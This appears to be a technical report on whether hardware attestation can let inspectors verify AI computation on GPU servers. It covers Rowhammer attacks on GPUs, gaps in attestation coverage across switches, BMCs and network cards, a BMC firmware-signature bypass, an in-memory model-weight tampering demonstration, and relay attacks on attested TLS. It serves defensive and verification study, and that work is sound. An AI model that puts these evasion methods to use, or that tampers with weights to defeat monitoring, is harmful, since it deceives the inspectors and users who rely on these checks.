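ECC is worth turning on, but on GDDR6 cards it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left it off by default. The GPU also counts the errors ECC repairs, and a sudden rise may indicate an attack, but GPUThor found that this counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors. An inspector would also be getting the count from software on the operator's machine. The operator could turn ECC off or report a false count unless measured software controlled both the ECC setting and the reporting.

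The IOMMU protects the host from a compromised GPU if the driver checks what it reads from the shared buffers. It does not protect other programs' data on the GPU, such as model weights and encryption keys.

Users can share a GPU by taking turns or by running programs at the same time through NVIDIA's MPS service, and the GPUBreach attack works in both cases. A feature called MIG instead divides a data-centre GPU into partitions with their own memory. The GPUHammer paper argues that MIG would prevent one tenant from flipping another's bits, as would confidential computing that gives each GPU to a single tenant. The GPUBreach paper, whose attack targets page tables, lists the effect of MIG as unknown.

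Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents attacks from other tenants on the same card, but it does not protect the machine from the tenant. The GPUThor attack with ECC enabled ran on a single-user machine, where an ordinary program gained control of the host. This matters to a cloud provider even if its customers never share a card, and to an inspector, who may suspect the tenant as well as the operator.

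An operator who can already replace any software on the machine does not need Rowhammer. These attacks become useful to a cheating operator or tenant when a measured image is supposed to restrict them, for example by allowing only approved GPU kernels. That restriction also makes the attacks harder, because flipping the bits requires running a specially written kernel. An image that cannot load new kernels is better protected than one that accepts any program, so satisfying the constraint premise also helps with persistence. The protection would be lost if the image let users, or an AI model with a code-execution tool, compile and launch their own kernels.

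## Parts of the server that the GPU's report leaves out

A GPU that runs only approved kernels can still produce a wrong result, because it depends on the rest of the server. CPUs supply its data and commands, switches carry results between it and other GPUs, and management controllers can update or restart it. Each of these components runs its own firmware. The coverage premise requires evidence about every component that can affect the result, but a GPU's report covers only that GPU.

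### Counting the components

The server that Gu and colleagues tested has eight H100s and two AMD CPUs. In a server of this type, four switches connect the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The server board has a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer that can control and update the server even when the server is off. NVIDIA's eight-GPU board, called HGX, has a controller of its own, the HGX Management Controller (HMC). Before network cards, the total is at least

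8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16

| Component | Number | Signed evidence in a confidential set-up | What the evidence omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | Yes | GPU kernels, model, data and amount of work |
| NVLink switch | 4 | Yes, when one CVM has all eight GPUs | The data passing through the switch |
| CPU | 2 | Yes, when running a CVM | Everything on the host outside the CVM |
| BMC | 1 | Not part of the GPU or CVM check | Everything |
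| HMC | 1 | Not part of the GPU or CVM check | Everything |

Attesting one GPU covers one of the server's 16 components. Attesting all eight GPUs covers eight, adding the switches brings the total to 12, and adding the CPUs brings it to 14. The remaining two have unusual power over the others. Some management controllers have a hardware root of trust and may be able to sign a record of their own start-up, but a verifier would have to collect and check that record separately.

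A site with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 such servers and 17,500 components with signed evidence. If one in a thousand fails its check for a harmless reason, as in the earlier example, the inspector has about 18 alarms to investigate instead of ten. The inspector also needs to know that all the evidence presented for a server comes from that server. Otherwise an operator could combine GPU reports from one machine with a clean switch report from another.

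### The host CPU and its firmware

Because the host CPU sends every launch command, an attacker who controls the host's software can change the computation without tampering with the GPU. The host's firmware starts before the operating system and keeps a privileged mode, System Management Mode, that can interrupt the operating system at any time. A TPM on the host can record this firmware, but the GPU's report does not include that record.

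A CVM is meant to protect a job even from a hostile host. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the boot firmware, System Management Mode, the host operating system and the hypervisor. A tenant therefore doesn't need to check the host's firmware as long as the CPU's protection holds. The host can still refuse to run the job. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the tenant must trust the operator for availability, and the protection doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, such as timing leaks.

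An inspector also needs to know what the host does outside the CVM. Gu and colleagues gave their CVM only one of the server's eight GPUs because the server did not support a CVM with several. An operator who did the same could present a flawless report on that GPU without accounting for the other seven.

### Switches and the traffic between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so operators split them across several. In one common method, each GPU multiplies its part of the input by its part of a weight matrix, and the GPUs then add up their partial results:

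y = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₈

Suppose the partial results are the numbers 1 to 8, so their sum, y, is 36. If a switch with altered firmware changed the fourth number from 4 to 9, the GPUs that received it would compute 41. Every GPU would have run the approved kernel on approved firmware, and all eight reports would pass. The switch could also copy the traffic, which contains intermediate results from users' prompts. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows why a verifier needs evidence about the switches.

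Hopper GPUs support confidential computing across several GPUs through a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPUs. Older descriptions say that GPU confidential computing cannot span several GPUs, which was true of the server Gu and colleagues used. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Protected PCIe requires H100 or H200 GPUs on an eight-GPU HGX board, along with a CPU enclave. Traffic between the GPUs stays unencrypted in this mode, so the switches that carry it handle readable data, and the persistence premise has to hold for their firmware too.

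Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs as well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the speed of each job with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and assumed the protection was secure without testing it.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
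|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Serving with poorly chosen software settings | 30–40% |

The training slowdown comes entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A 90-day training run would take roughly 10 to 13 days longer, which gives an operator a reason to turn the encryption off. The GPU's report should show if the operator does this, because it covers whether the measured settings fit confidential mode.

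Confidential mode on Blackwell also blocks *multicast*, in which a switch sends one GPU's data to several others at once. If the switches do not hold the encryption keys, a compromised switch could delay or drop traffic but could not read it or alter it unnoticed. The verifier would then need to trust the switches less than on Hopper.

The same mode disables GPU tracing in NVIDIA's profiling tools to stop them from leaking tenants' protected data. Developers use this tracing to see which GPU kernels ran and for how long, so disabling it removes a record that an inspector might have wanted.

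### From a server to a rack

NVIDIA also sells Blackwell in racks that work as one large machine. The GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 compute trays, and nine switch trays connect the GPUs. Each switch tray is itself a computer, with a CPU, a TPM and a Linux-based operating system that NVIDIA calls NVOS. The GPUs, CPUs and switch-tray computers add up to 117 components, not counting the switch chips, management controllers and network cards.

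According to NVIDIA's attestation documents, switch-tray attestation currently covers the core boot firmware, drivers and security settings. The TPM signs eight registers, but NVIDIA supplies reference values for only two of them:

| Register | What it records | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core boot firmware and built-in drivers | Yes |
| 1 | Platform settings | No |
| 2 | Other firmware drivers and programs | No |
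| 3 | Settings for those drivers and programs | No |
| 4 | Bootloaders | No |
| 5 | Boot manager settings and disk layout | No |
| 6 | Manufacturer's own entries | No |
| 7 | Secure boot policy and signing authorities | Yes |

Suppose an operator installs an older bootloader that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature from the same authority. Register 4 would change, but registers 0 and 7 could stay the same, so a verifier relying on NVIDIA's reference values would accept the tray. The verifier could instead take its expected value for register 4 from a tray it trusts, but it would have to do this again after every update, and an inspector may have no trusted tray. None of the eight registers is meant to cover the programs that run on NVOS, through which administrators change the switch's settings.

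### Network cards

When training runs across many servers, network cards carry results between them. With one card per GPU, the eight-GPU server has 24 components instead of 16. A network card can read and write a server's memory without going through the CPU, so on an ordinary server a compromised card could copy or alter a job's data. More capable cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, are small computers with their own operating systems.

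Network cards such as BlueField can sign evidence about their own firmware. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how BlueField does this with the DICE and SPDM standards. The evidence can identify the card and its firmware, but it does not show whether the traffic through a card with approved firmware is a chatbot's replies or the results of an undeclared training run.

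A CVM treats the network card as hostile. Gu and colleagues explain that software in the CVM encrypts outgoing data before placing it in shared memory that the card can reach. A compromised card can drop the data but can't read it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, which they describe as inherently harder in confidential mode. Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers, so the 10–13% overhead on a single server may underestimate the overhead of these runs.

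### What control of a BMC allows

A BMC lets administrators repair a server remotely. They can see its screen, use its keyboard, change its firmware and restart it. An attacker who takes over the BMC can do the same, and security software on the host may not detect the attack.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) reports 18 vulnerabilities in widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). Without the source code, the company's own attack researchers found these flaws and wrote nine working exploits. In one attack, they recovered a username by timing the BMC's replies. This worked because the BMC compared names character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. A weakness in the login protocol, publicly known since 2013, then gave them a hash of that user's password to crack offline. Another bug let them run their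 own code during a login attempt, without any password. The firmware lacked standard defences that make such bugs harder to exploit.

From the BMC, the team used the remote keyboard and screen to change the host's start-up settings and open a command shell on it without a password. The BMC could also write directly to the flash chip that stores the host's firmware settings, and the team used this to turn off secure boot. NVIDIA reported the bugs to AMI, which worked on patches with its customers.

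Turning off secure boot would change register 7 in the host's TPM at the next start. Write access to the flash chip could also enable a worse attack, which the team did not report trying. On some machines, the first program that takes measurements is stored in flash. If no hardware checks that program, an attacker could replace it with one that starts altered software but sends the TPM the expected fingerprints. In the toy example, it would send 41, 17 and 63, and the register would hold 95 as usual.

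The HMC on NVIDIA's GPU board has also had security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes a flaw on Hopper's eight-GPU boards that could give a BMC administrator full control of the HMC. Possible effects included running code and tampering with data. Six months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) described the same kind of flaw on the Blackwell-generation GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. NVIDIA released fixes for both. An attacker who first broke into the BMC could have used such a flaw to get closer to the GPUs, although the GPU should still refuse firmware without NVIDIA's signature.

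Researchers keep finding flaws in BMCs. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in products from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. The company's scans found about 86,000 BMCs that anyone could reach over the internet. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described ways to bypass the login in OpenBMC, whose source code is public.

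These bugs matter most to a tenant or an honest operator who wants to keep attackers out. A dishonest operator does not need them, because it already has the BMC's administrator password. It can use the BMC's normal functions to restart a server before an inspection or boot it from a different disk.

### How altered BMC firmware passed a signature check

*Broken Trust* (Anton Ivanov, 2025) explains how the security company Binarly got altered BMC firmware past the signature check that is meant to keep updates genuine on Supermicro servers. Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, but it published working examples, and Supermicro confirmed the vulnerabilities.

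A Supermicro firmware image contains a list of the regions that the signature covers. Before installing an update, the BMC hashes the listed regions in order and compares the result with the signed value. Because the list is inside the image, an attacker can edit it. In this simplified example, A, B and C stand for the bootloader, the operating-system kernel and the remaining files, and X is the attacker's kernel:

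| | Genuine image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | A | A |
| Position 2 | B | X |
| Position 3 | C | C |
| Position 4 | Empty | B |
| Positions on the list | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 |
| Data hashed | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Software started | A, B, C | A, X, C |

The hashes match, so the BMC accepts the altered image, but it then starts the kernel from position 2 as usual. In the real images the signature also covers the list, so the attackers put the genuine list in spare space and had the BMC hash that copy. Uploading the image required administrator access to the BMC, which an operator would have.

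One of the boards, the X13SEM-F, had a hardware root of trust that should have stopped altered firmware from starting. Binarly changed 512 bytes of the kernel, and the altered kernel still ran because the start-up check covered only the bootloader. A signed record with the same coverage would not have shown the change.

Supermicro took three rounds of patches to fix the problem. Binarly bypassed the first, released in January 2025. The second required the list to include the region where the list is stored. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how to satisfy this rule on the X13SEM-F by including only one byte of that region and moving the rest elsewhere. According to Ivanov, the third round, in January 2026, blocked this whole approach and prevented a return to older firmware. But on the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already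 controls that system might be able to skip it.

### Altering a model in memory

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that, in an October 2026 demonstration, the security company Eclypsium used lower layers of the server to remotely alter an AI model's weights on an NVIDIA platform. One change made the model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

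Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also lists memory controllers and management processors among the components that control a running model. Eclypsium describes an "integrity gap" between the model the server loaded and the one producing answers, in a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The persistence premise then fails for the weights, even though a hash made at loading time would still match.

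Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these results because it sells continuous monitoring of firmware and hardware. It also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) presents the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, which was launching its own security platform. However, 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. Changing weights in memory is also plainly possible for anyone with enough control over an unprotected machine.

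It is less clear how far the attack applies to a protected machine. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Confidential computing is one such protection. When it is on, an attacker who controlled the host or the BMC would still have to break into the CVM or defeat the CPU's encryption.

### Which changes a verifier could detect

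Most of these changes would not alter the GPU's report. A verifier could detect some of them from other records, if it collected those records and knew what values to expect.

| Change | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| An attacker takes over a running BMC or HMC | No boot record |
| The BMC turns off the host's secure boot | Register 7 of the host's TPM, after a restart |
| The BMC installs a different VBIOS on a GPU | The GPU's own report, after a restart |
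| An altered kernel runs on a Supermicro BMC | A signed BMC record, but only if it covers the kernel |
| A switch tray starts an old bootloader | Register 4 of the tray's TPM, if the verifier has its own expected value |
| Someone alters a model's weights in memory | No boot record; a new hash of the weights in memory could |

NVIDIA recommends keeping BMCs on an isolated network, updating them promptly and watching for changes to their firmware or logins. This is good advice, but an inspector would have to trust the operator to follow it. Signed records from the BMC and HMC covering all their firmware would be better evidence. Even those would not show what administrators did with the BMC, because its genuine firmware lets them restart the server, change the server's boot settings and install other software.

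## Joining the GPU's report to a CPU enclave

A GPU's report omits the driver that controls the GPU and the host software around it. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the CPU to cover both. Gu and colleagues note that the mode needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) built with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The driver and the AI software run inside the CVM, and the CPU signs its own report on how the CVM started. A verifier with both reports may be able to learn which software controlled the GPU and which firmware the GPU loaded.

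### From launch to an encrypted session

Before the CVM runs, the hypervisor loads its first pages of memory. The CPU adds each page to a running hash, much as a TPM extends a register:

new hash = H(old hash || page address || H(page contents))

The final value is the *launch measurement*. If a dishonest hypervisor loads different pages, the measurement will differ from the approved one. The first pages often hold only the CVM's own firmware, so the firmware has to measure or check the operating-system kernel, and the kernel has to check the rest of the image. The CPU also encrypts the CVM's memory with a key unique to that CVM.

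The GPU driver inside the CVM then opens a session with the GPU, using the SPDM protocol. The two sides need a shared secret, but every message between them crosses hardware that the host can observe. They can create the secret with a *Diffie–Hellman exchange*. In a toy version, both sides work with powers of 5 and keep only the remainder on division by 97. The driver picks the secret number 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 28. The GPU picks 4 and sends the remainder of 5⁴, which is 43. The driver computes 43³ and the GPU computes 28⁴, and both get 64. An eavesdropper sees 28 and 43 but, with numbers of realistic size, cannot practically work out the secret. SPDM also has the device sign its side of the exchange, so that a program on the host cannot pose as the GPU.

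The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect messages to and from the GSP, which manages the GPU, and six protect data and commands for the SEC2 security processor. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data in bulk.

Next, software in the CVM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it against NVIDIA's reference values. If the check succeeds, work can begin. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, and the host cannot read the protected region of the GPU's memory, so all data passes through a *staging buffer* in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts or signs each item before placing it there, and the receiver checks it. For bulk transfers, both sides also keep counters, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host resends it.

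### Intel's combined check

A remote verifier still needs to receive both reports. Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, offers a combined check. As Intel (2026) describes it, a client program collects a signed TDX report from the CVM and, through the driver, reports from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the TDX report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed result. Intel then issues its own signed statement that includes NVIDIA's result. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no statement, although an operator can reduce this dependence by running the GPU check locally.

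The statement gives an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and details for each one. Intel's description of the architecture does not support treating a pass as proof that the CPU and GPUs form one protected machine, because the client collects the two kinds of evidence independently and the GPU can be in a local or a remote server. Using the same nonce for both reports would show that both are recent, but not that they came from the same machine.

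Software inside the CVM can supply the missing link. A CPU report has a 64-byte field, called *report data*, which the CVM's software fills in before the CPU signs. After checking the GPU, the software could enter

report data = H(nonce || H(GPU report))

so that the CPU's signature also covers the GPU's report. Tinfoil's measured start-up program does something similar when it adds the GPU's result to the CPU's evidence. However, the CPU signs whatever the software enters. A modified program could insert a report from a GPU in another building, so the verifier must first recognise the program from its launch measurement.

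### The case for pairing

Pairing means a verifier no longer has to trust most of the host. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, confidential computing excludes the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor from the *trusted computing base*, the components a user has to trust. The operator controls all three, and an inspector would otherwise have to examine them. The same protection makes it much harder to alter a model's weights from the host or the management controller.

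Joining the reports also lets a verifier connect a named software image to a genuine GPU. Suppose an image contains one model and a program that serves it, has no means of loading anything else, and refuses to use a GPU that fails the image's check. If the CPU's report shows this image's measurement, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine GPU is taking its commands from known software. The verifier needs both reports to conclude this, because the GPU's report is compatible with any program and the CPU's report does not identify the GPU. The method works on hardware that operators can already buy, usually without changes to the AI software.

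Large services already rely on this arrangement. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed WhatsApp's AI message summaries and found that the system's enforceable guarantees depend mainly on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode.

### Conditions on the image

The launch measurement is useful only if the verifier has an approved value to compare it with. For an inspector to have such a value, somebody must first review the image's source code and confirm that the image was built from that code.

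The image also has to prevent the tenant from loading other code. In the earlier example, a company switches from running an approved chatbot to fine-tuning a forbidden model. A general-purpose image would have the same launch measurement for both jobs, so pairing would not expose the switch unless the image restricted what it could run or logged what it loaded.

Even a restricted image can have bugs, and these matter more once the CVM controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM can fully configure the GPU, so anyone who takes over the CVM effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. They cite a dozen studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX that require prompt firmware and microcode updates. A verifier should therefore also check the firmware version in the CPU's report and reject old versions.

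### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

Encryption between the CVM and the GPU is supposed to keep the host from reading or altering their traffic. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 paired with an AMD CPU. They identified six data paths and examined what each exposed to the host.

| Path | Purpose | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the GSP | Managing the GPU | Message headers, including queue positions, which it can alter |
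| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small reads and writes by the driver | Timing, which hints at the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reporting invalid memory accesses | When a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Managing a shared address space | Some queue positions and completion signals, which it can alter |
| Memory wiping | Erasing freed GPU memory | The wiping commands, and completion signals that it can alter |
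| CUDA | Loading and running users' programs | Unknown |

The first path had the clearest weakness. The driver encrypts the body of each message but leaves the header readable. The messages are in a queue, and a table in ordinary memory lists the address of each part of the queue. An attacker on the host first has to find this table. Its first entry is its own address, so the attacker can look through memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own location. The test CVM had 64 GB of memory, so the search would cover at most

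2³⁶ / 2¹² = 2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million pages

which is a small job for a computer. The headers then reveal when the driver sends commands and, for longer messages, often which type of command it is.

The host can also change the numbers that mark the next message to read or write. If it moves the marker from the second waiting command to the third, the GPU may skip a command. The host could also try to repeat commands or change their order. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the leak by copying the headers from memory, but they described the manipulation only as a possibility that could partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's work. The host can't write its own commands because it doesn't have the encryption key.

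Other paths had smaller weaknesses. The team timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. When the driver sets up unified memory, it leaves the queue positions unprotected but signs the commands, so the GPU should still detect an altered command. The completion signals for memory wiping are more worrying because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends to the driver have no protection. A false signal might make the driver treat memory as wiped too early, although the team did not demonstrate this.

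The CUDA path matters most to a verifier because it carries the model's weights, the GPU kernels, their arguments and the launch settings. Most of its software is closed-source. Intercepting calls to an encryption library revealed which keys CUDA requested. This suggests that CUDA encrypts its traffic, but it doesn't show that every item gets the right protection.

The known leaks reveal a tenant's patterns of activity, not its prompts or weights. An inspector would worry more about altered commands, because the operator under suspicion controls the host. The team recommended encrypting the headers as well and reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

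### Direct encrypted access

Newer standards would remove the staging buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets rules for assigning a device to a CVM, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link between the CPU and the device. Intel's version of this is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues outline the process:

1. The host asks to assign a GPU to the CVM.
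2. A security manager on the CPU side authenticates the GPU through SPDM and checks its measurements.
3. The security manager passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision.
4. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic.

Queue positions and completion signals could then stay in private memory, where the host cannot read or alter them. The CPU's hardware would also enforce which GPU is connected to which CVM, so the verifier would depend less on the driver for the binding premise. But the GPU would gain direct access to the CVM's memory, so an attacker who took over the GPU, perhaps through a firmware bug, might also reach the CVM's logs and programs. TDISP also doesn't restrict which kernels the GPU runs.

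Deployment had only begun by mid-2026. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver state that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for the link encryption and device authentication, with more planned. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their Blackwell server. Buying a Blackwell GPU does not by itself provide the faster protected connection that NVIDIA's white paper lists as a Blackwell feature.

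### Relaying a genuine report

A remote client also needs to know that its connection leads to the CVM described in the report. Most such connections use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In a TLS handshake, the client and server perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the server signs a record of it with its private key. *Attested TLS* adds the CPU's report to the connection. In many designs, the server sends the report during the handshake, and the report-data field contains a hash of the server's public key and the client's nonce.

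This can fail in a *diversion attack*, where an attacker sends a client to a different server running the same software. An operator may run the same approved image on many machines, all with the same launch measurement. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that the attack works against two designs that replace the usual TLS certificate with attestation evidence. The client can verify that the server runs the right software, but not that it is the server the client meant to reach.

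A *relay attack* goes further, because the attacker receives the client's data directly. Suppose an attacker controls the host and has stolen the private key that a CVM uses for TLS. With the toy numbers from earlier, the attack works like this:

1. The client picks 3 and sends 28, along with a nonce. The attacker forwards both to the genuine CVM.
2. The CVM picks 4 and replies with 43, its public key, and a CPU report that covers the key and the nonce.
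3. The attacker passes on the key and the report but replaces 43 with 25, which is 5².
4. The attacker signs this altered exchange with the stolen private key.
5. The client finds that the report, nonce and signature are all valid.

The client now computes 25³, which leaves a remainder of 8, and the attacker gets 8 from 28². The client therefore encrypts its data with a key the attacker knows, while the CVM has computed 64. If the report had covered the shared secret, the client would have found evidence of 64 instead of the 8 it expected. But the report covers only the public key and the nonce, which are the same in both cases.

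*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports tests of seven choices for the report-data field using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, normally assuming that the encryption itself is unbreakable. All seven allowed relay attacks. The paper distinguishes between tying a report to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and to the key that encrypts the client's data. Only the last gives the client direct evidence about who can read its data.

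In March, Sardar reported that none of the seven choices tied the report even to the shared secret. In September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gave revised results for a slightly different list of seven. Three choices on the new list include an *early exporter*, a value that TLS derives near the start of a handshake. These three tie the report to the shared secret but still allow relay attacks.

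| Contents of the report-data field | Tied to shared secret | Tied to handshake key | Tied to data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce, the server's public key, or both | No | No | No |
| An early exporter, alone or with other values | Yes | No | No |
| The team's proposed value | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column reflects a timing problem. The server sends its report before the key for the client's data exists, so the report can't include a value derived from that key.

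### Affected systems and replies

The team named several deployed or published systems as vulnerable. Most of their developers agreed, according to the timeline that Sardar and colleagues published.

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing | Acknowledged the flaw publicly in February 2026, and published two more advisories rated critical in August |
| A proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
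| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published a security advisory in July |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July and switched to attesting after the handshake in September |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | No acknowledgement listed |

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. An attacker can exploit it only after extracting the confidential VM's temporary TLS private key, through physical access or leaks from the processor. No patch was available when the entry appeared.

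Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina replied for Cocos AI in *TLS and TEEs*. They accepted the finding but argued that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the enclave. Cocos AI also creates a new key for each connection, which gives an attacker less time to steal one. This defence is fair against an attacker with only network access but weaker against an operator who owns the hardware. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already extracted keys from enclaves. They planned to adopt the team's proposed value and to explore attestation after the handshake.

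Meta's case shows that an audit can miss this kind of flaw. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker who compromised one session could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including the client's TLS nonce in each report, and the auditors wrote that nobody could then replay a report on another connection. That nonce is one of the seven choices that Sardar's team found insufficient. According to Sardar, the auditors had not used formal methods such as ProVerif. Sardar also disputed that a TLS nonce provides freshness and argued for a separate attestation nonce.

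Van Lare (2026) replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one type of protocol, not in the hardware or in attestation generally. Van Lare wrote for Anjuna, a company that sells an alternative. In Anjuna's approach, each enclave must pass attestation before it receives a shared secret, which it uses to set up its connections, so a machine that has never passed attestation would not have the secret. The distinction between protocol and hardware is correct, but the alternative does not clearly stop the attacker in the vulnerability entry. Someone who can extract a TLS key from an enclave may be able to extract the shared secret as well. The secret also has to reach the right enclave, which raises the same question of how to tie a report to a connection.

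Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then the key that encrypts the client's data exists, so the CVM can include a value derived from that key in the report. An attacker with a stolen TLS key could still complete a handshake, but would need a CPU report for that session, which the genuine CVM would not produce.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting that the server's Diffie–Hellman value came from inside the CVM. In the example, this would expose the replacement of 43 by 25. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, so that clients can avoid machines where physical attacks are likely. This could help a tenant who trusts a particular cloud provider, but not an inspector who suspects the organisation that owns the machine.

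An operator could cheat without stealing a key by keeping one compliant server and directing every remote inspection to it while the other servers do forbidden work. Tying a report to a connection does not prevent this, because the inspector really is connected to the compliant server. The inspector would have to link reports to particular hardware, for example by recording the identifiers of the CPU and GPUs in each server at installation and then sealing the server. AMD's reports can include a chip identifier, which Cocos AI can check using its policy file, and NVIDIA's include a unique identifier for each GPU.

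### The cost on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead of protection varied from job to job on their server, which paired eight B200 GPUs with Intel TDX. Part of the overhead comes from sending commands to the GPU, and part from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model with modified software, various request sizes | 1 | 1.2% fewer tokens at the median, 6.5% at worst |
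| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model with standard software | 1 | 34–39% fewer tokens |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% fewer tokens |
| The same model and answer length | 8 | 2.8–3.6% fewer tokens |
| The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% fewer tokens |
| Training a model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% more time |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision | 8 | 13% more time |
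| Training the same model in 8-bit precision | 8 | 24% more time |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model produces. On a single GPU, each command took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. One popular serving program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the expected delay was

185 × 12 ≈ 2,200 microseconds

The measured delay was 2,280 microseconds, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Sending the commands in one bundle avoids most of this delay. In a test program with about 181 commands per step, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

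Software changes can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. It affects training more than well-tuned serving, because the GPUs exchange results throughout a training job. Reducing the precision from 16 to 8 bits makes the calculations quicker but leaves much of that traffic unchanged, so encryption takes up a larger share of the time. A regulator who required protected training would therefore slow it by roughly a tenth to a quarter, whereas protection would slow most serving jobs by a few per cent.

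These figures come from one server, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the CVM takes. Those times would matter if a verifier required frequent restarts. Protection also slows model loading. One test moved data to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second with protection and 51.6 GB a second without it. At those speeds, a 140 GB model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three.

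### The five premises after pairing

Pairing the GPU's report with a CPU enclave strengthens some of the premises behind a claim about later computation, but each of those premises then depends on the CPU or on software that the CPU measured.

| Premise | What pairing adds | What the verifier now relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Evidence about the driver and the rest of the CVM's image | A launch measurement that leads to checks on every relevant file and setting |
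| Persistence | Protection of the driver and programs from the host | The CPU's memory protection, and an image without exploitable bugs |
| Constraint | Nothing by itself | An image that permits only the claimed computation |
| Key secrecy | Nothing | Secret signing keys in both the GPU and the CPU, and often a secret TLS key |
| Binding | An encrypted session between the CVM and a genuine GPU | Approved software that reports the right GPU, and a connection tied to the CPU's report |

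Coverage improves the most, although the CPU's report still describes only one CVM and doesn't cover other GPUs in the same server. Key secrecy becomes harder to satisfy because the verifier now has to trust the keys of two manufacturers. The CPU's key is especially important because an attacker who could forge a CPU report could claim the launch measurement of an approved image while running something else, and attach a genuine GPU report.

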